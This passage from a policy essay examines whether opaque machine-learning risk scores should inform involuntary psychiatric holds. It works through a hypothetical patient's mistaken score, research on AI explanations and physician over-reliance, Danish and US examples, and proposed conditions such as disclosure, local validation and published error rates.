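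In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, wrong predictions either had no significant effect or misled people, and accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations. Explanations seemed to make participants less confident when predictions were wrong, which is desirable, but the study was too small to be sure.

Some studies have found that explanations help. Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when a model highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave only its prediction. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training also made more accurate judgments about radiology reports when they saw explanations.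 *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit too, but the study included only correct advice, so it cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors.

Greater trust in a program is not always good. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Eiband and colleagues found that explanations containing no real information could produce about as much trust as genuine ones. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that found that clear and relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can lower it.

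None of these experiments involved commitment, and most concerned images. An explanation of Owen's score would be easier to check than an explanation of an X-ray diagnosis in one respect, because the physician can ask him about a police contact. However, bone density should have struck clinicians as an odd reason to diagnose pneumonia, and their accuracy still did not recover. A police contact sounds relevant to violence, so Owen's physician might be even less likely to question it.

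### Do approximations mislead or help?

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) argues that regulators should not require after-the-fact explanations of medical AI, because these may not be the actual reasons behind a prediction. They therefore give users only what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the model works. A tiny change in the input can also produce a very different explanation. And when something goes wrong, a plausible but inaccurate explanation can make the cause harder to find.

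They would rather have regulators require well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let users see how a model's output changes when they vary the inputs. A counterfactual does much the same, so their objection applies much more to the formulas and lists of contributions than to rerunning Owen's record without the police entry.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, which the *Hastings Center Report* published in 2026, replied that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They make several arguments:

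- Scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are literally false.
- In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, which is a practical kind of understanding.
- Explanations sometimes make clinicians more accurate, as with Senoner's radiologists.
- People rely on physicians' explanations, which can be biased or inaccurate too.
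- An explanation can help a clinician justify a decision if she also knows who designed the system, how they tried to avoid bias, and how reliable it is. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call this background an "institutional explanation".

The argument about simplified models is correct but incomplete. Selbæk and Hammer's predictor, built entirely from such explanations, came fairly close to the accuracy of the original models. But a simplification that works well on average can still fail for an individual patient. Scientists test their simplified models against observations, and a hospital should likewise test an explanation by changing the entries it lists and rerunning the program.

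An institutional explanation, like a good track record, would not help Owen find the clerk's mistake.

The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he actually fears for his own position. They accept that his stated reason is a poor guide to action, because finding the money would not change his mind. An inaccurate explanation could mislead Owen in the same way. If his score were attributed to the hammer when the police entry had contributed most to it, he might spend his hearing talking about the hammer, and his score would hardly change even if he won the point.

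They also suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before seeing the program's. Recording a judgment first would have helped in Owen's case, because it would have shown that his physician was inclined to release him.

The two papers disagree less about commitment than about medicine in general. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions that raise questions of justice, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine. For those decisions, they recommend a readable model, even if it is less accurate. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of a later article by Babic and Cohen, Price (2025) writes that people truly need to understand decisions when procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, which surely includes decisions to confine someone. Hatherley and colleagues draw their examples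 from ordinary medical care and call after-the-fact explanations only a partial remedy.

### What an explanation could add at a hearing

Suppose the hospital asks a court to hold Owen for longer. A hospital witness could testify that LIME and SHAP both rank the 2017 police entry first, and that the program gives a score of 0.19 without it. Owen's lawyer would then know to obtain the police report, and the judge could rely on the corrected score.

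For this purpose the explanation only has to point to an entry worth checking, even if it doesn't describe the trees faithfully, because running the program again supplies the proof. The lawyer should also be able to request other runs, much as Huang and Grote propose, since the hospital may have chosen the method or comparison group that made its case look best.

An explanation would add much less if the police entry were correct. It would show that an old fight had raised the score, but not that the fight made Owen dangerous now. The hospital would still need evidence for that, such as what he said to his neighbor or how he behaved on the ward. Reading out each factor's contribution might make the score sound better supported than it was, because the same program produced them all.

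Running the program again without the prednisone would tell the judge less. If the score fell from 0.44 to 0.41, she would know that the prescription had raised Owen's score slightly, but not whether the program had treated the drug as a temporary cause. She would still have to ask the physician how much of the danger had passed when Owen stopped taking it.

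## Which uses of an opaque model could be allowed, and on what conditions?

An explanation can help Owen only after the hospital has scored him. Before that, a legislature or hospital has to decide whether physicians should see such scores and what they may do with them.

There are four main options. A ban would keep opaque models out of any decision that ends in coercion. A readable-first rule would allow an opaque model only if whoever wanted to use it showed that no readable model performed as well. A validation rule would allow any model that had passed adequate tests. A stated-grounds rule would let physicians see the model's score but allow them to hold someone only if they could justify the hold without it.

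### Banning opaque scores from coercive decisions

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, recommended in 2017 that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems. A ban limited to coercion is narrower and has some support among people who work on such models. Starke, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as fig leaf?*, interviewed 15 experts on machine learning in psychiatry at German and Swiss institutions. One said that relying on unexplained predictions would turn patients into "objects who can no longer understand where certain recommendations come from", and thought this was incompatible with self-determination.

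Under a ban, Owen would have gone home, because his physician was inclined to release him until she saw the score. A ban is also easy to enforce, since nobody has to work out how much a score influenced a decision.

The loss from a ban depends on how much better the model predicts suicide attempts than physicians do. Figures from Mass General Brigham's emergency departments allow a rough estimate, if we assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the hospital sets each cut-off to wrongly flag 10% of the patients who will not attempt suicide. Of the 24 patients per 1,000 who will attempt it within 90 days, the model would flag about nine and the clinicians' ratings about four, so a ban would lose about five correct warnings per 1,000 patients. But either method would also flag about 98 people who would not attempt suicide, so a hospital could not defend holding everyone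 flagged by either one. At this level of accuracy, a ban would mostly deprive physicians of some useful prompts to examine a patient more closely.

### Readable models first

Rudin's proposals put the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model. The hospital has to decide in advance how large an advantage would matter, because otherwise the vendor can present any small difference as decisive. It might ask for five more correct flags per 1,000 evaluations, with no increase in false alarms, at a hospital whose records the vendor did not use to build the model.

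A readable score can be useful even if it is only moderately accurate. Griffith et al. (2021) studied an aggression-prevention protocol paired with an electronic version of the DASA, the seven-item checklist that PRIME's developers used for comparison. Compared with the baseline period, the odds of an aggressive incident were 44% lower and the odds that staff gave as-needed medication were 36% lower. Physical aggression was too rare for the study to show an effect on it. Michigan's four state psychiatric hospitals also use the checklist daily, along with care planning. The state reports 47% fewer patient injuries, according to Open Minds' *New Risk Assessment Tool At Michigan’s State Psychiatric Hospitals Reduces Incidents*.

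Neither result shows how much the checklist contributed, because staff also changed how they responded to patients. But a ward with a good protocol and a simple checklist may gain little from a more accurate score.

The readable-first rule would not prevent every bad hold. Owen would still have scored over the cut-off on the points table if his physician had not asked about the 2017 police record. The rule also delays the use of any opaque model that is better, and once such a model has done better in the comparison, the rule does not limit how physicians use it.

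### Permission after testing

London's argument for accuracy leads to a rule that an opaque model must be validated. Some of the experts in the German and Swiss interviews held similar views. One had no great objection to an opaque model that was 90% accurate if the readable alternative was only 70% accurate. Another thought most physicians would have to trust a committee of specialists who had examined the program in detail, much as they already trust laboratory methods they do not fully understand.

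The validation rule would keep out programs that only their vendors had tested, but it depends on trustworthy tests, and several of the experts doubted that the field produces them. One suspected that many "external" validations are not independent, because researchers already have the outside data while building the model and can adjust it until it passes. Another complained that developers use explainability as an excuse to skip the expensive work of measuring the right populations. This expert wanted to know what data a program was trained on and considered its internal weights irrelevant to users.

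That is a good reason to distrust a polished explanation of a poorly tested program. But explanations may still be useful once a program is well tested, and 15 people interviewed in 2020 and 2021 cannot represent the whole field.

Even a very well-tested program makes some mistakes, and under this rule the hospital could hold Owen because of one.

### Grounds that stand without the score

The stated-grounds rule follows most directly from the cases on due process and detention, which require reasons the patient can contest. Ruth's hold would pass easily because she had gone nine days without food. Owen's should fail, but his physician could hide that by writing a note about the hammer.

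To enforce the rule, the hospital would have to make physicians record a provisional decision, with reasons, before the program displayed a score. If Owen's physician had written "release" and then seen a score of 0.44, she could have asked him about the police record or phoned his sister. She could have changed her decision only if she had found a new fact she could state.

She could also have asked a colleague. In Switzerland, two experts each interview a defendant separately for about an hour, according to *Out of their minds?* (2023), a paper on AI in forensic psychiatry. An emergency department could not do this for everyone, but it could call a second physician when the score and the first physician's judgment conflict. The second physician should not see the score, or the two opinions would not be independent.

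The rule's main drawback is that a program might detect a real danger that nobody can put into words. Suppose 100 people have high scores although their physicians would release them, and 20 of them would seriously harm someone if released. A second look finds good grounds for holding eight of the 20, and apparently good grounds for holding ten of the other 80. If holding people always prevented harm, the rule would fail to stop 12 people from harming someone and would confine ten people needlessly. Holding all 100 would prevent every harm but confine 80 people needlessly.

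A frightened physician can also usually find something to write down. The rule will constrain her least when the facts are already alarming, as they were in Owen's case.

### From a phone call to a locked ward

How high a risk should be before anyone acts on it depends on what the action does. Let c be the harm done by the action, as a share of the harm done by the event, and let e be the share of events that the action prevents. For a person whose risk is p, the action does more good than harm only if p × e is greater than c. The break-even risk is therefore c / e. These invented values show how it rises:

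| Action | Harm of the action (c) | Share of events prevented (e) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a crisis plan | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Sending police to bring someone in | 4% | 40% | 10% |
| Holding someone for five days | 20% | 50% | 40% |

On these numbers, Owen's score would just about justify a hold. If holds prevented only a quarter of events, the break-even risk would be 80%. If holds made harm more likely, as the Allegheny County study suggests for judgment-call cases, no score would justify one. The formula also trades Owen's freedom against his neighbor's safety, which many people would reject even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

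The next table applies three of the rules to each place where a score could be used. It leaves out the readable-first rule, which applies the same way at all of them.

| Where the score enters | What a false alarm does | Ban | Validation rule | Stated-grounds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Unwanted call, wasted staff time | Allowed | Allowed if tested | Allowed |
| Prompting an evaluation | Police pickup and possibly a hold | Barred if the person cannot refuse | Allowed if tested on hotline calls | Allowed if the caller's account is enough |
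| Informing the physician | Up to 120 hours' confinement | Barred | Allowed if tested in emergency departments | Allowed if she has other sufficient grounds |
| Evidence in court | Weeks or months more | Barred | Allowed if tested for extensions | Allowed only as support |
| Deciding alone | Confinement that nobody has considered | Barred | Allowed in principle | Barred |

The last row shows a weakness in the validation rule. On its own, the rule would let a sufficiently accurate program commit people without a physician, though Pennsylvania's commitment law would still forbid that.

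All four rules can allow a score that leads only to an offer of help, such as the closer outpatient care that the Danish researchers propose for patients their admission model flags. That help has to be available, however, and Perfalk and colleagues note that the Central Denmark Region was not systematically using any of the methods that researchers have studied for reducing involuntary admissions.

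The hospital must also keep such scores away from anyone who can send the police. If hotline officials could look them up, they might send the police to a patient because of a score that had earlier led to an offer of help.

### The Danish restraint tool

The same Danish region has been preparing another model for use on its wards. Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues (2019) used the records of 5,050 patients to predict mechanical restraint, which usually means strapping a patient to a bed with a belt. Staff restrained 100 of them between one hour and three days after admission. The model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.87, and at a specificity of 94% it identified 56% of cases. Applied to all 8,869 admissions in the study, those rates would produce about 56 correct flags and 526 false ones, a PPV of roughly 10%.

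That could be good enough for the intended purpose, a planned early-warning system that would help staff find patients who could benefit from more intensive treatment (Hansen 2019, *Big data can spot psychiatric inpatients*). Denmark also aims to have 30% fewer episodes of belt restraint, physical holding and forced emergency sedation per 100,000 residents by 2030, according to the Danish Health Authority's *Årsrapport for Task Force for forebyggelse af tvang i psykiatrien for 2025*.

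In November 2024, five years after the 2019 study, Perfalk and colleagues wrote that they were still introducing a tool based on the model. Other Danish projects have met legal obstacles at this stage. *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), a draft evaluation for Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, covers 40 public AI projects. Six were in operation, all in legally simpler areas such as administration. Several others stopped because no law clearly authorized them to process the personal data they needed.

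The restraint tool predicts coercion so that staff can avoid it, so even a ban could allow it, provided that staff never cited the score as a reason to restrain someone. Its effect depends largely on how staff react when it flags a patient. If a nurse spends an extra hour with the patient, a false alarm does little harm. If staff grow wary and keep the restraint belts ready, a false alarm could lead to a restraint that would not otherwise have happened. The 2019 study tested only the predictions, so it cannot show which reaction is more likely.

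### When police carry out the evaluation

Using a score only to prompt an evaluation is still coercive, because the person cannot refuse to go. An officer at the door may also frighten someone like Ruth, who already believes that people want to poison her.

An evaluation often leads to a hold. Physicians in Allegheny County would presumably hold a smaller share of the people whom police brought in only because of a score, but even at half their usual rate of 78%, 100 false alarms would lead to 39 holds. The Toronto studies found that patients who arrive with the police are also more likely to get a false alarm later, whether staff or a program rates them. One mistaken score could therefore help produce another at the hospital, and the physician might think the second confirmed the first.

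The best test of coercion here is whether the person can refuse. Even under a ban on using opaque models for coercion, an official could send a nurse or a caseworker because of a high score, since the person can turn the visitor away. To send police, the official would need a caller's account that justified it without the score.

Some counties might want to use scores only to avoid sending police. An official could send a nurse first when someone's score is low. This would spare some people a frightening encounter, but it could fail people who have little contact with services. If Ruth's records had been almost empty, she might have scored low, and an official who trusted the score might have left her without food for another week.

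The hardest cases are night calls in a county with no crisis team, when a caller says only that his brother "isn't himself" and the model gives the brother a very high score. If officials need better grounds than that, nobody will go and occasionally someone will die, but if the score is enough, police will take many people from their homes who were in no danger. A county that wants to act on such scores should first pay for people other than police to respond to these calls.

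### Is "a human decides" a real safeguard?

All the experts Starke and colleagues interviewed thought that physicians should keep the final say, and one pointed out that a physician has to sign. Signing makes the physician responsible, but it does not show that she could have spotted a mistake.

Physicians often follow bad advice. *Out of their minds?* describes an experiment in which US psychiatrists chose medication for imaginary patients. They were no more accurate when a model gave them correct recommendations, and less accurate when it gave them wrong ones with persuasive explanations. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a study in which primary-care physicians changed their treatment recommendations in nearly two-thirds of the cases where an AI system's recommendation differed from theirs. Some of those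 changes were presumably improvements. The article also cites a review in which up to 30% of physicians under time pressure abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion.

People sometimes catch a program's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because emergency physicians, like hotline workers, have their own information to compare with a score. But the study doesn't show that workers caught most of the wrong scores.

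Ben Green makes the broadest criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to whoever made the final decision. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

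A hospital could gather such evidence fairly cheaply. It could give its physicians 50 practice cases, ten of them with a wrong entry like Owen's, and count how many errors they caught. Once the program was in use, the hospital could compare the decisions physicians recorded before and after seeing the score. If physicians changed "release" to "hold" 40 times in a year but "hold" to "release" only twice, the program would be increasing confinement, whatever its official role.

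Training should aim to improve judgment rather than increase confidence. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, a randomized survey experiment, found that basic information about these systems increased staff trust in them. Greater trust may help a hospital introduce a program, but it could also make a physician less likely to question Owen's 0.44.

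### Should hospitals have to use such a program?

The article in Psychiatric Times sets out a debate about whether accreditors should require emergency departments to use AI to assess suicide risk. This was the topic of the 2026 National Psychiatry Resident Debate competition, not a pending rule.

Supporters argue that accreditation standards already require validated suicide screening, and that a program would do the full record review that clinicians often only claim to have done. They also say that hospitals can audit and correct a program's biases more easily than a clinician's. Their main statistic is the Mass General Brigham model's higher AUROC in emergency departments. They attribute this result to adding a model to clinicians' assessments, but the study tested the model alone.

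Opponents cite an assessment of 23 earlier reviews of AI suicide prediction, which rated only 4% highly rigorous. They also point out that most flags would be false alarms. At the rate of suicide attempts in the Mass General Brigham emergency departments, even if a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 18% of the patients it flagged would attempt suicide.

Their most telling argument is that mandatory scoring could lead some physicians to ignore the program and others to hold patients to protect themselves. The article reports that where scoring is mandatory, clinicians develop alarm fatigue within a month and click through the warnings by reflex. They also take on legal responsibility for each warning they dismiss.

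The opponents suggest running randomized trials in emergency departments first. That seems right, because a mandate would require hospitals to use a program before anyone had shown that it helped patients.

### Conditions for using a score

If a hospital lets physicians see an opaque score, it should tell the patient in writing as soon as she can understand the notice, and keep a copy for her lawyer. The notice should give the score, the main record entries behind it, the cut-off, and what the physician had decided before seeing the score. The hospital should not wait for a court hearing to disclose this, because many holds never reach a court.

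The lawyer also needs an expert who can run the program. Pennsylvania's right to an expert begins at the 90-day stage, so the county would have to make a statistician available well before then. Under an agreement protecting the vendor's secrets, the statistician could rerun the program on Owen's record without the police entry. One expert in the German and Swiss interviews wanted programs that could answer questions from patients as well as doctors and indicate when they had no answer. A statistician with access to the program could do much of this.

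Local testing is necessary because models can perform worse at a new site, as Menger and colleagues found in the Netherlands. It is also slow. A hospital that evaluates 1,000 people a year, 2.4% of whom attempt suicide, would see about 24 attempts a year. It would need about four years to record the roughly 100 attempts required to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that the model flags. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their records, and they should not let the score influence holds in the meantime.

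The hospital should publish its rates of missed cases and false alarms by race, sex, housing status and how patients arrived. It should include the number of people behind each percentage, because a reassuring figure for a very small group is weak evidence. It should also publish how many flagged people in each group it held, and how often physicians had first decided to release them.

Finally, permission to use the program should expire, perhaps after two years, unless the hospital shows that the program still works and that patients do better when physicians see the scores. Without an end date, someone like Owen would have to prove that the program had become unreliable. If the hospital cannot afford the tests, its physicians go back to deciding without the program.
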